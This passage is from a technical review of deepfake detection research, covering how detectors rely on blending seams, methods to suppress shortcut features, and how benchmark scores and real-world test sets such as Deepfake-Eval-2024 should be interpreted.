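The averages also obscure large differences between types of fake. On fakes from Diff2Lip, a lip-sync program that pastes its output back into the frame, BlenD scored 98.0%. On the reenactments in Celeb-DF++, it scored only 66.2%, compared with 90.8% for GenD. GenD evidently uses cues in the reenactments that BlenD has not learned. The two detectors were trained on different real images as well as different fakes, so it is unclear where GenD's advantage comes from.

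In *Can We Leave Deepfake Data Behind in Training Deepfake Detector?*, Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2024) had already argued for keeping deepfakes in the training data. They point out that a self-blend contains only blending clues, a blend of two people adds a mismatch of identity, and a deepfake has both, plus traces of the generator. In earlier experiments, detectors trained on a simple mixture of deepfakes and blends had done worse than detectors trained on blends alone. Cheng and colleagues attributed this to the way the network organised its features, and made it predict the three clues separately. They report that the detector then benefited from both kinds of fake.

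Using both also scored higher in the later figures from Yermakov and colleagues, even without that change. With real videos from FF++, the mean AUC was 87.6% for self-blends alone, 88.8% for deepfakes alone and 91.1% for both, although the last average includes one more dataset.

Detectors can also be combined after training. The three-detector average mentioned earlier, which reached 94.0%, combined GenD, BlenD and FS-VFM, but BlenD and FS-VFM score just as well without GenD. Yermakov and colleagues take this as a sign that the two use different cues, because FS-VFM is the least sensitive to blending. That may partly explain the result, but GenD is highly sensitive to seams, and it reaches 93.1% when combined with BlenD. Adding GenD to BlenD therefore gives two-thirds of the gain that adding FS-VFM does.

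### Whether the seam is a shortcut

Together, the experiments show that seams strongly influence several leading detectors, but not that seams are the only important cue. This influence doesn't by itself make the seam a shortcut, meaning a feature that doesn't reliably indicate forgery outside the dataset.

The best argument for treating blending seams as legitimate evidence is that detectors trained to find them transfer to other datasets. Yermakov and colleagues trained the same network on real videos from five datasets, paired either with each dataset's own deepfakes or with self-blends, and tested it on the other datasets.

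| Source of the real videos | Mean AUC elsewhere, trained on the dataset's own fakes | Mean AUC elsewhere, trained on self-blends |
|---|---|---|
| FF++ | 88.8% | 87.6% |
| Face Forensics in the Wild | 81.5% | 91.7% |
| DeepSpeak v1.1 | 82.0% | 90.7% |
| Celeb-DF++ | 74.5% | 89.6% |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 67.6% | 90.0% |

The network trained on DeepSpeak v2's own fakes scored 99.6% on that dataset's test videos and 67.6% elsewhere, as one would expect from a shortcut. Training on self-blends gave only 80.1% on DeepSpeak v2 but 90.0% elsewhere. The seam is also physically connected to the forgery and, unlike the length of an opening silence, it indicates the same label from one dataset to the next.

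The opposing argument is that a seam shows only that someone combined two image regions, not that AI made either of them or that anyone meant to deceive. A detector that treats every seam as a sign of a deepfake will falsely flag harmless edits and miss fakes that have no seam. The false alarms make the seam a shortcut, but the missed fakes don't, because a cue can be good evidence where it occurs even if many fakes lack it.

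### A retouched portrait

The edit in the third test is essentially what a photographer does when selecting the face in a portrait and brightening it by 10%. If the selection has a hard edge, GenD nearly always scores the edited portrait as more likely to be fake than an unedited one. That might be useful to a picture editor who forbids local retouching, but it is misleading for someone asking whether AI generated the face. With a soft edge, GenD's score rises much less even though the face is just as bright, so the score depends more on how the edit is blended than on how much the face changed.

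Beauty filters are a more common kind of retouching. In *Deceptive Beauty*, Concas, La Cava and colleagues (2025) trained two older networks on Celeb-DF and applied a skin-smoothing filter to the test images. They kept each network's threshold at the point where it had mislabeled real and fake images at equal rates before filtering.

| Network | Images | Real faces called fake | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
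| AlexNet | original | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| AlexNet | strongest smoothing | 57.0% | 8.0% |
| VGG19 | original | 30.2% | 30.1% |
| VGG19 | strongest smoothing | 25.0% | 48.4% |

The same filter made AlexNet classify more faces as fake and VGG19 classify more as real. Both networks were already weak detectors, and Concas and colleagues didn't examine whether the filter left a seam, so the result provides little evidence for or against the Alpha Blending Hypothesis. But it does show that harmless retouching can shift a detector's classifications in either direction, and that a study of one detector doesn't reliably predict how another will behave.

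One remedy would be to train detectors on harmless edits labelled "real", though the second test did something similar with self-blends and AUC fell by 6.5 points. Unless a detector has another way to tell the two apart, learning to ignore harmless seams also makes it less sensitive to the seams around face swaps. The trade-off may not have to be so severe, since FS-VFM reacted far less to brightened faces than GenD did and still averaged 90.0% on the 15 datasets.

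### A wholly synthetic face

A fully generated face has no seam, so a detector that depends on seams should perform poorly on it. Shiohara and Yamasaki found this in 2022, when their detector scored only 69.1% on faces from StyleGAN, which generates the whole image. More recent detectors can do worse. In tests by Yermakov and colleagues on the fully synthesised faces in RedFace, a 2025 image dataset, BlenD scored 71.5%, Effort 29.7% and GenD 23.9%. When a real photograph was paired with a generated face, GenD therefore gave the photograph the higher fake score about three times out of four. One possible reason is that a generated face is more uniform than a photograph that has been edited or repeatedly compressed.

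GenD's weakness on the avatars in DeepSpeak v2 is a milder case, and other detectors share it. The average AUC of six detectors ranged from 78.1% to 89.8% across the three programs that paste a face or mouth back into the frame, and from 60.9% to 69.7% across the three that don't. The programs differ in other ways too, so this only suggests that pasting makes fakes easier to detect.

A later experiment isolates the effect of the training fakes much better. In *TwinD*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on FF++ deepfakes and two kinds of artificial fake. One is a simplified self-blend with a round mask, and the other is a real frame passed through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Many recent generators produce images with the rebuilding half of such a network, the decoder, which leaves faint traces. The team put real pixels back into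 part of each rebuilt frame so that the detector would learn to recognise the traces even when they covered only part of the image.

They then trained versions on one kind of fake at a time. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Fakes used in training | Mean AUC, ten datasets of pasted faces | Mean AUC, five datasets of fully synthesised frames |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 97.9% | 95.3% |
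| FF++ deepfakes only | 96.6% | 70.9% |
| Round-mask blends only | 97.2% | 73.4% |
| Rebuilt frames only | 64.9% | 91.4% |

Training on FF++ deepfakes gave almost the same result as training on blends that contain no AI-generated pixels. This is the strongest evidence that FF++ mainly teaches detectors to recognise compositing. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the detector trained on FF++ alone also saw less varied real faces. Blends made with round masks worked slightly better than those made with face-shaped ones, which suggests that the detector responds to a mismatch between regions and doesn't need a face outline.

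Decoder traces and seams are largely separate kinds of evidence. The final TwinD detector, which averages the parameters of three training runs, scored 98.1% on pasted faces and 95.6% on fully synthesised frames, compared with 96.2% and 78.1% for the best earlier detectors. A detector can therefore be sensitive to seams and still perform well on wholly synthetic faces, provided it also learns a second cue from its training data. Yermakov and colleagues did not report how TwinD scores retouched portraits, and all the blends in its training set are labelled "fake".

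### Suppressing shortcut features inside a model

In *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to find the shortcut within the network and weaken it, rather than change the training images. They assumed that features which identify the program that made a fake are unlikely to help detect fakes made by other programs.

They trained a linear probe to predict the forgery method from the detector's features, then used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to find the few feature directions that best distinguished the methods. A detector using only these directions kept most of its accuracy on the category of fakes it had trained on, but its AUC fell sharply on other categories.

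Wang and colleagues used the directions in two ways. The first works during training. A network learns by following a gradient, which shows how to change its features to reduce its errors, and the method removes part of the gradient g:

g_new = g − αPg

Pg is the part of the gradient g along the method-revealing directions, and α is the fraction of it to remove. If g has a component of 0.6 along those directions and 0.8 along the others, α = 0.7 reduces the 0.6 to 0.18 and leaves the 0.8 unchanged.

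The second technique edits a detector after it has been trained. It finds neurons that contribute strongly to the real-or-fake decision and also help identify the forgery method, then reduces their output. Reducing it to zero worked best.

The tests used DF40, a large dataset with four categories of fakes: face swap, reenactment, full synthesis and face editing. The detectors in the table were trained only on reenactments.

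| Network and test category | Unchanged | Gradient method | Neuron editing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception, face editing | 37.7% | 67.4% | 90.7% | 76.4% |
| Xception, full synthesis | 67.7% | 76.1% | 83.7% | 74.0% |
| ResNet-50, face editing | 40.3% | 60.5% | 40.6% | 64.0% |
| ResNet-50, full synthesis | 67.7% | 76.0% | 70.0% | 77.8% |

The large jump from 37.7% to 90.7% was in the face-editing category, which contains fakes from only one program, and the same technique barely helped ResNet-50 on those fakes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to ResNet's structure, which lets information bypass the edited neurons. Combining the two techniques helped ResNet-50 but made Xception worse than neuron editing alone, perhaps because together they removed too much. Gains were also much smaller with other training data. For Xception trained on face swaps, the average over the four categories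 rose from 92.4% to 93.6% with the gradient method and to 92.5% with neuron editing.

The experiments show that weakening certain features can improve performance on unfamiliar fakes, but those features may include genuine traces of forgery specific to one program. The procedure might also leave the seam untouched. If every program in the training set pastes faces in a similar way, the seam doesn't help the probe tell the programs apart, so it would not count as a shortcut by this test. Wang and colleagues tested only on DF40's deepfakes and real videos, so it is unknown whether either technique reduces false alarms on retouched faces.

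## What a benchmark score measures

A detector that responds to seams can score well on any test set where nearly all the fakes have seams. Whether the score shows skill at detecting deepfakes therefore depends on the test as well as the detector. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If a teacher reads out a spelling test in a noisy room, the marks partly reflect how well the pupils can hear. Researchers use deepfake benchmarks to measure forensic skill, the ability to recognise traces that manipulation leaves in an image or video.

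Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) distinguish two further kinds of validity in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*. External validity is whether a detector's performance carries over to other generators, platforms and kinds of processing. They use "consequential validity" to mean whether correct detection prevents harm. For example, when someone tried to impersonate a Ferrari executive, the recipient stopped the attack with an identity check based on shared knowledge rather than by analysing the media.

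A score can carry over to another dataset and still lack construct validity, as happened with the classifiers that used only file size and duration.

### The frozen-model audit

Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, tested benchmarks by checking how well a model with no forensic training could do on them. Their argument has five steps:

1. An encoder trained on ordinary images or videos, without deepfake labels, learns general features and not forensic ones.
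2. If the encoder stays frozen, a linear probe can use only information that those features already contain in a simple form.
3. The probe's score therefore shows how much of a benchmark a model can solve without forensic skill.
4. On current benchmarks, such probes score nearly as high as specialised detectors.
5. These benchmarks therefore mostly reward a general understanding of images or video, and a high score is weak evidence that a specialised detector has learned anything forensic.

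For faces, they used DINOv3, one of the three encoders in GenD. At each layer of the network, they averaged the features over each face crop and trained two standard linear classifiers on the results, logistic regression and a ridge classifier. They trained on Celeb-DF v2, whose fakes were all made by one face-swap process, and tested on Celeb-DF++. Li and colleagues, who built both datasets, had already retrained eight detectors for the same test.

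The second benchmark is a useful check on the method, although it contains no deepfake faces. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced this benchmark, AIGVDBench, which has more than 440,000 videos and covers 31 video generators. On this benchmark, Pagon and colleagues used V-JEPA 2, a video encoder. The probes and the specialised detectors were all trained on real videos and fakes from one generator, Open-Sora.

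| Test set | Best probe | Best listed detector | Other listed detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF++ | 79.7% | 83.0% (Effort) | 67.5% to 72.3% |
| AIGVDBench | 88.5% | 89.8% (Effort) | 77.7% to 89.4% |

The figures are AUCs averaged over generators, and the AIGVDBench row covers only the ten best detectors. On ASVspoof 2019, a probe for synthetic speech also came close to the best specialised system, with an equal error rate of 4.8% compared with 4.0%.

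Pagon and colleagues recommend that anyone building a benchmark first run a linear probe on it, and that researchers whose detector barely beats the probe show that the detector succeeds in cases where the probe fails. They don't recommend using linear probes as detectors.

### Why some generators are harder to detect

The probe's AUC on Celeb-DF++ ranged from 60.5% to 94.8% depending on the program that made the fakes. To explain the spread, Pagon and colleagues measured how far each program's fakes lie from the real and fake training items in the encoder's feature space. They used the Fréchet distance, which summarises each group of items by its average features (μ) and by how those features vary together (the covariance matrix Σ):

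d = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁) + tr(Σ₂) − 2 tr[(Σ₁Σ₂)^½]

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

Suppose that on this one feature the real training faces average 0, the training fakes average 4, and every group has the same standard deviation. A new program whose fakes average 3 is at distance (3 − 0)² = 9 from the real faces and (3 − 4)² = 1 from the training fakes. Pagon and colleagues subtract the second distance from the first, which gives a margin of 8. A program whose fakes average 1 has a margin of 1 − 9 = −8, so its fakes should be harder for the probe to detect.

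The margin partly predicts difficulty. Its correlation with the probe's AUC reached about 0.74 on AIGVDBench and 0.63 on Celeb-DF++, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. These are the highest values across all layers. At the layer where the Celeb-DF++ probe worked best, the correlation was only 0.38.

Pagon and colleagues conclude that some generators add little to a benchmark because their fakes resemble those in the training data. That may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence, because the distance and the probe use the same features. A linear classifier trained to separate two groups tends to give a new group the label of the nearer one. A stronger test would be whether the margin also predicts which generators are hard for detectors built on other encoders.

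### Layer choice and averages

The probe scores are somewhat inflated because Pagon and colleagues chose the best layer by its score on the test videos. This version of DINOv3 has 24 layers, so with two classifiers per layer, 79.7% is the best of 48 results. The choice of layer matters a lot. Logistic regression scored 79.7% at layer 6 but 48.3%, slightly worse than guessing, at layer 11. The ridge classifier reached a similar peak of 78.3%, though at layer 19, so the overestimate may be small. Measuring it would require choosing the layer on separate validation videos.

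A larger problem is that similar averages can hide very different abilities. On AIGVDBench, the best probe trails Effort by only 1.3 points overall. But on videos from the commercial generators Luma and Pika, the probe scored 69.6% and 66.0%, while Ma and colleagues report 92.1% and 89.2% for Effort. These two generators account for the probe's entire shortfall, since it and Effort average about the same on the other 29. Effort therefore meets the demand that a detector succeed where general features fail, at least on these two generators. However, Ma and colleagues did not restrict the content or resolution of the commercial videos, so Effort may have benefited from differences unrelated to forgery.

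The same may be true of Celeb-DF++. In the results from Li and colleagues, Effort averages 95.0% on seven face-swap programs, 81.7% on seven reenactment programs and 72.5% on seven talking-face programs. It scores above 95% on five of the seven face-swap programs, higher than the probe scored on any program. Effort trained only on face swaps, and what it learned evidently carried over to other face-swap software. Its overall average of 83.0% does not show this.

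### Forgery traces in general features

The first step of the audit's argument is also open to question, because an encoder can learn forgery traces without deepfake labels if its training data contains enough AI-generated pictures. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested them on four collections of real and AI-generated images from social media and internet forums. The probe on DINOv3 averaged 94.0% accuracy, compared with 85.0% for the best specialised detector. The probe on DINOv2, the previous version of the encoder, averaged only 63.6%.

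Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the growing number of synthetic images on the web, from which newer encoders learn. *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight* (2025) reports that newer encoders associate synthetic images with concepts such as "AI-generated". The explanation remains unproven, because DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in other ways, and Zhou and colleagues had no controlled comparison of encoders trained with and without synthetic images. But if they are right, the probe succeeds on such images partly because the encoder had learned to distinguish them from real ones before anyone trained it to detect fakes.

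*SSAFE* (2026) also reports that frozen encoders separate real and synthetic images well, and presents this as a way to build a simple detector. Pagon and colleagues interpret a similar result as a weakness in the benchmark. Testing on independently collected images can help decide between these interpretations, since a probe that relied on the quirks of one dataset should do badly on them. For whole-image generation, the results from Zhou and colleagues favour *SSAFE*'s more optimistic interpretation.

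Zhou and colleagues found that frozen features did poorly when only part of an image had been edited, as with a pasted face. Yermakov and colleagues found similar evidence in an ablation of GenD, where they removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. They compared the full method with a linear probe trained on the final layer of each encoder, and trained all the models on FF++.

| Encoder | Probe, mean of 14 datasets | GenD, mean of 14 datasets | Probe, Celeb-DF++ | GenD, Celeb-DF++ |
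|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.0% | 91.2% | 75.6% | 85.9% |
| PE | 70.7% | 91.4% | 79.5% | 89.5% |
| DINOv3 | 74.9% | 91.6% | 68.3% | 83.5% |

The probes average 15 to 21 points below GenD, so general features are far from solving these face benchmarks, at least when the probe uses only the last layer. CLIP, from 2021, also does slightly better here than the much newer DINOv3. One would expect the opposite if a probe's success on faces came mainly from exposure to synthetic images.

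The two sets of experiments are not directly comparable. Pagon and colleagues searched every layer and trained on Celeb-DF, which shares its real videos with the test set. Their DINOv3 probe scored 79.7% on Celeb-DF++, 11 points above the last-layer probe in the table, and the search over layers may account for much of that gap. A fair comparison would train the probe and GenD on the same videos and choose the probe's layer on validation data.

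Even then, the gap between them would measure whatever training on fakes had added, which could include a shortcut as well as forensic skill. A small gap would be just as ambiguous, because the encoder may already contain forgery traces. The audit does establish that a high average alone can't show a detector needed its special design. Its stronger conclusion, that the benchmarks mostly reward general understanding, is doubtful for whole-image generation and poorly supported for pasted faces.

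### Datasets that share real videos

A benchmark score can also mislead when the training and test data are related. The audit's Celeb-DF++ test has this weakness because it reuses Celeb-DF's real videos, although it introduces new manipulation programs. The probe and the specialised detectors had the same advantage, so comparing them is reasonable, but their scores might be lower on videos of other people.

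Collins, Li and Nguyen (2026), in *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection*, sorted 22 test sets into families whose members share people and real videos. The largest families are:

- the subsets of FF++;
- three versions of Celeb-DF, together with DFDM, a dataset built to identify which program made a face swap;
- DFDC and an earlier preview of it;
- the two versions of DeepSpeak.

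Eight other datasets stand alone, which leaves 12 units. Overlaps are easy to miss. Collins and colleagues first treated DFDM as independent, then found that it contains 48 of the 178 real test videos in Celeb-DF v2. They still count DeeperForensics-1.0 separately, although it reuses real videos from FF++. Their main conclusions hold if it is grouped with the FF++ family instead.

These overlaps affect averages that count each dataset equally. Three of the 14 datasets in GenD's average (Celeb-DF v2, Celeb-DF++ and DFDM) belong to one family, so the same false alarm can count against the detector more than once. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), which tests a detector trained on FF++, uses a stricter standard for cross-dataset testing. It classes DFD, a Google dataset filmed with actors, as too similar to count, and its main analysis treats only Celeb-DF v2 as cross-dataset.

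### How the choice of split creates a gain

Collins and colleagues wanted to know whether sophisticated ways of combining detectors really outperform an average. They used four detectors trained on FF++: one based on DINOv3 that examines single frames, one based on V-JEPA 2.1 that uses motion, a small network that looks for unusual frequency patterns, and a model pretrained on faces. They left these unchanged and compared three ways of combining them:

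- a weighted average gives each detector a fixed weight based on its reliability;
- a router chooses different weights for each video;
- feature fusion trains a new linear classifier on the features from all the detectors.

Each method learns from labelled videos in the other test sets, so a related dataset can give it an unfair advantage. The table shows how the gain in AUC changes as the split between training and test data becomes stricter.

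| Held out for testing | Related material still in training | Feature fusion, gain over weighted average | Router, gain over plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random videos | Videos from the same dataset | +3.71 points | +0.36 points |
| One dataset | Other datasets in the family | +1.19 points | +0.16 points |
| One family | None | +0.28 points | −0.07 points |

With a whole family held out, neither gain is statistically significant.

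Another common protocol holds out one manipulation but keeps the dataset's real videos and its other fakes in training. Under this protocol, feature fusion beat the weighted average by 2.6 points. To find out why, Collins and colleagues separately varied the training split and the way they averaged the results. They ran 12 tests of each combination, using four sets of detectors and three training runs.

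| Held out for testing | Results averaged by | Gain from feature fusion | Significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manipulation | manipulation | +2.57 points | 12 of 12 |
| One manipulation | family | +2.17 points | 12 of 12 |
| One family | manipulation | −0.45 points | 0 of 12 |
| One family | family | +0.21 points | 0 of 12 |

The gain from feature fusion depends almost entirely on the training split. The method learns what real and fake videos from one dataset look like, which helps it detect other fakes from that dataset. Someone who has labelled material from the source they need to check could benefit from this. But the gain is not evidence that the method is better at detecting fakes from a new source.

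The 12 tests reuse the same videos, so they are much weaker evidence than 12 independent experiments. The stricter test also has limited power because there are few families. A single run could reliably detect only a gain of about 2 points or more from feature fusion, so a smaller gain remains possible. The evidence on the router is better, with an equivalence test putting its average within half a point of a plain average.

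The paper also explains why a common estimate of a router's potential is misleading. A router's output is a weighted average of the detectors' scores, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. If two detectors give a video 0.3 and 0.8, the ideal output is 0.8 for a fake and 0.3 for a real video, but choosing between them requires knowing whether the video is fake. A program with access to the labels reached an AUC of 99.97% this way. The weighted average reached 94.9%, and a router could not be expected to close that gap.

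### Hard videos and low false positive rates

Some benefits of combining detectors remained under the stricter split. The weighted average beat the best single detector by 4.2 points when each was scored on its own worst family. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of real videos, combining detectors also raised the share of fakes caught from 56.7% to 64.8% in the main comparison. A separate paired analysis found a gain of 21.2 points, presumably because it pools the videos differently. Both the worst-family gain and the gain at a low false positive rate were significant under every split in the table of hold-out methods.

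Collins and colleagues also counted the videos that every detector misclassified. The share fell from 15.2% with one detector to 7.1%, 4.6% and 2.3% as they added the others. This share can't rise when another detector is added, and even a detector that guessed at random would be expected to halve it, as the last one did. The gains in the combined score are better evidence that the added detectors helped, since an unhelpful detector could have lowered that score.

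These results also show that AUC is a poor guide to performance at a strict threshold. A plain average and the weighted average differ by about 0.2 points of AUC, but at a 1% false positive rate the plain average catches 62.1% of fakes and the weighted average catches 64.8%.

### When a score is evidence of forensic skill

A benchmark score is evidence of forensic skill to the extent that other explanations for it have been ruled out. The simplest check is to compare the detector with classifiers trained on the same data but using only silence, file size or frozen general features. On average, GenD outperforms the classifier that uses frozen general features by a wide margin. When a detector's lead is small, results for individual generators can show whether it detects fakes that the simpler classifier misses.

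The real and fake items should also differ as little as possible apart from the manipulation. That means making each fake from a real video in the same test set and saving both the same way. Ma and colleagues converted all the videos in AIGVDBench to one compression format for this reason, although differences from earlier compression can remain.

Test data must be separate from everything that shaped the detector, including the data used to choose its final version. GenD's developers, for example, used validation videos from Celeb-DF++ and DeepSpeak to help choose which version to test, so its scores on those datasets are weaker evidence than its scores on unrelated ones. An average over families of related datasets, with several training runs and an estimate of uncertainty, is also more informative than one that counts each dataset separately.

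A test set needs retouched portraits labelled "real". Without them, a detector that flags every blended face can score as well as one that distinguishes retouching from a face swap.

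## Generalisation to fakes the detector was not trained on

Outside the laboratory, the material a detector has to classify may differ from its training data in three ways. A fake may come from a new generator, such as a face-swap program released after the detector was trained. The real footage may come from a new source, with different cameras, people, lighting and compression. Or the manipulation may be of a new kind, such as an avatar when all the training fakes were face swaps, or a crowd scene in which only one face is fake.

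These changes cause different errors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and flags 5% of real videos. A new generator can lower the 90% but can't affect the 5%, because real videos contain nothing from any generator. A new source of real footage can raise the 5%, and it can also change the 90% because most of the picture in a pasted-face fake is real footage. A new kind of manipulation may leave its traces outside the face crop, where the detector can't find them. AUC combines these errors into one number, so you can't tell from a lower AUC which change caused it.

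### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

The contest behind the DFDC dataset gave an early measure of how well detectors generalise. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) explain in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that Facebook, now Meta, withheld two test sets from the entrants. A leaderboard showed results on the public set of 4,000 videos, but the private set of 10,000 decided the winners. The private set included deepfakes found online, and half of the set came from the internet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Identifying 'deepfakes' remains major challenge in cyberspace*, so the real footage and the generators changed at the same time.

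More than 2,000 people took part in Meta's Deepfake Detection Challenge. *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (Meta, 2020) reports top scores of 82.56% on the public set and 65.18% on the private set. Meta calls the measure accuracy in one place and average precision, a different quantity, in another, so neither score can be compared directly with an AUC.

The two scores also come from different models. The Deepfake Detection Challenge website reports that the winner had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and that the next four had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. Some reshuffling is normal, because luck usually contributes to the top score among thousands of entries. But with 4,000 test videos, luck is unlikely to explain more than a few points of the 17-point difference.

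Dolhansky and colleagues called detection an unsolved problem but concluded that a model trained only on DFDC can generalise to deepfakes in circulation. The contest supports this conclusion only weakly, by showing that the best models retained some ability to detect fakes in the private set.

### How Deepfake-Eval-2024 was made

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from material that people came across in 2024 and suspected of being fake. Most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website where journalists and fact-checkers, and later the general public, could submit media for checking. Users of X (formerly Twitter) could also submit a post by tagging a bot, and the team added posts that X's Community Notes had flagged as possibly manipulated.

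After items without a photorealistic face were removed, the dataset contained 1,072 real and 964 fake videos, 767 real and 1,208 fake images, and a large audio collection. The material came from 88 websites, and the speech was in 52 languages.

Three experienced labellers and four research interns labelled the items. They searched for each item's original source and for articles by fact-checkers, and examined the item itself. They counted an image without a traceable source as fake if it showed at least three typical signs of AI, such as waxy skin, malformed hands or misspelled text. In videos, the main sign was how well the lips matched the sound. They counted face swaps made in 2023 or later as fake because most swaps by then used AI. If they couldn't decide, they marked the item "unknown" and left it out.

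### Results on Deepfake-Eval-2024

Chandra and colleagues tested three open-source video detectors as published. They then trained the detectors further (fine-tuned them) on 60% of the new data and tested them on the other 40%. The table gives the video results.

| Detector | AUC on its original test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUC after fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
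| GenConViT | 96% | 63% | 82% | 75% |
| FTCN | 87% | 50% | 71% | 65% |
| Styleflow | 95% | 51% | 56% | 53% |

Calling every video real would give 53% accuracy, so fine-tuning did almost nothing for Styleflow.

The paper's text reports an average drop of 50% for video and gives 0.58 as the highest AUC of any open-source model. Neither number matches the table. The average AUC falls from 92.7% to 54.7%, a drop of 38 points, or 41% of the starting value, and GenConViT's AUC is 63%, above the stated maximum. Calculating the relative drop in the same way gives the paper's figures for images (45%) and audio (48%), so the 50% for video is probably a mistake. Others have repeated the 50% figure, including Miyachi and Uys (2026) in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*. The corrected drop is still severe, because the detectors lose about nine-tenths of their advantage over random guessing.

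The original scores for FTCN and Styleflow already came from cross-dataset tests. Yermakov and colleagues list both detectors as trained on FF++, and Chandra and colleagues took FTCN's 87% from tests on Celeb-DF and Styleflow's 95% from tests on four datasets other than FF++. Good scores on academic datasets they were not trained on therefore did not predict how these detectors would do on circulating videos.

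The scores of three open-source image detectors fell from 94–99% to 52–56%. Fine-tuning helped little, although the results for one of them, NPR, are unclear because the main table gives its AUC after fine-tuning as 73% and the supplement gives 55%.

Commercial tools did better. Chandra and colleagues tested six video models and eight image models from companies that worked with TrueMedia.org, without letting the companies see the test data. The best video model had an AUC of 79% and an accuracy of 78%. Among the image models, one had an AUC of 90% and an accuracy of 82%, and another had an AUC of 88% and an accuracy of 86%. The researchers don't identify which company made which model.

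### Whether human analysts exceed 90%

Chandra and colleagues estimate that forensic analysts would be at least 90% accurate on this material, and say that no commercial model reached that level. They base the estimate on a review of about 10% of the data, in which the head of the labelling team disagreed with the first label on 6.6% of the videos and 9% of the images. Most disagreements were over whether an item should count as "unknown". One labeller chose "real" and the other "fake" on only 2.1% of the videos and none of the images.

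Two people who follow the same rules can agree and both be wrong, for instance if they accept a skilful fake because a reputable outlet published it. Measuring accuracy would require items whose origin is known for certain, such as fakes the researchers made themselves.

The comparison with detectors is also uneven because the analysts could search the web for the original recording, while a detector receives only the file. The analysts could also label an item "unknown", and the benchmark leaves those items out. A fake with no visible flaws and no traceable source would have received that label, so the benchmark probably lacks some of the most convincing fakes of 2024.

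### Items that people already doubted

How Chandra and colleagues collected the items also affects the scores. People rarely submit an ordinary holiday video for checking, so the real items in the benchmark are mostly ones that looked odd to someone.

Suppose a platform carries 10,000 real videos, and a detector flags as fake 2% of the 9,900 ordinary ones but 30% of the 100 that make viewers suspicious. It flags 198 + 30 = 228 videos, a false positive rate of 2.3%. A benchmark containing only the 100 suspicious videos would give a rate of 30%. Both rates are correct, but a platform scanning every upload needs the overall rate, while a fact-checker needs the rate for suspicious videos.

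Selecting videos that puzzle people matters only if those videos are also hard for detectors, and they may not be. Chandra and colleagues examined the detectors' mistakes and found that many had no feature a person could identify as the cause. The selection may therefore make the benchmark harder for people without making it much harder for detectors. Comparing the detectors' accuracy on these videos and on randomly chosen posts from the same websites would show how much harder the selection makes it for them.

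### Political fakes on social media

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, a collection with stronger outside evidence for its labels. The study selected 232 images and 173 videos that had spread on social media between 2018 and September 2025 and that journalists or fact-checkers had verified. People had wrongly called some of the real items deepfakes. The collection isn't limited to faces.

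A model that called everything fake was 86.2% accurate on the images and 81.5% on the videos, which implies that each group contains only 32 real items. Only four of the nine commercial image tools and none of the three video tools were more accurate than that model.

The results look better when measured by AUC. Twelve academic detectors trained on AI-Face, a dataset covering many generators, reached AUCs of at most 74.8% on images and 73.7% on videos. Four commercial tools scored between 94.5% and 96.2% on images, but the best commercial score on videos was Hive's 78.0%.

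GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, did better than every commercial detector, with 96.6% on images and 85.3% on videos. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models of this kind benefit from looking up current information online. If GPT-5 did so, it may have recognised some well-known fakes from news coverage, and those correct answers would be little evidence of how well it can judge a new fake.

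### A hundred difficult images

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compares 36 commercial, general-purpose and open-source models on 79 fake and 21 real images, all chosen by hand to be difficult. The fakes include face swaps on ordinary selfies, stills from AI-generated video, avatars, and real photographs in which a phone's AI tool altered a small area. Seventy-eight of the 100 images measure 256 pixels or less on the longer side.

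The commercial service Neural Defend had the highest AUC, 97.9%, and three of the other four commercial services scored between 89.0% and 92.3%. The best open-source detector, DRCT, reached 86.6%. Most other open-source detectors scored below 70%.

GenD was among them, and its DINOv3 version, which averages 91.6% on 14 academic datasets, scored 59.7% here. It caught 19 of the 79 fakes and flagged 6 of the 21 real images. GenD was trained only on fakes made by altering faces in video, so much of this material was of a kind new to it. The small number of real images also makes the score imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% margin of error is about ±13 points, so the result is compatible with guessing but not with 91.6%. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the set as a stress test, not an estimate of accuracy in the field.

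### Invented politicians

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of famous fakes in *CivicBench* by using invented politicians. They gave the same 1,350 prompts to eight open video generators, producing 10,800 clips of speeches, debates, protests and similar scenes. For comparison, they collected 2,632 real clips, mostly from official sources such as the White House and the US Senate. The fakes are fully generated, so the benchmark tests general detectors of AI-generated video, not face-swap detectors.

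Published detectors, trained on a general video benchmark, had AUCs between 44.8% and 78.1%. Cakiroglu and colleagues then built their own detector, Tau-Anchor, which reached 94.1% without training on any CivicBench clips. A large drop in performance on new material is therefore not inevitable, although developers who design both a detector and its test have an advantage.

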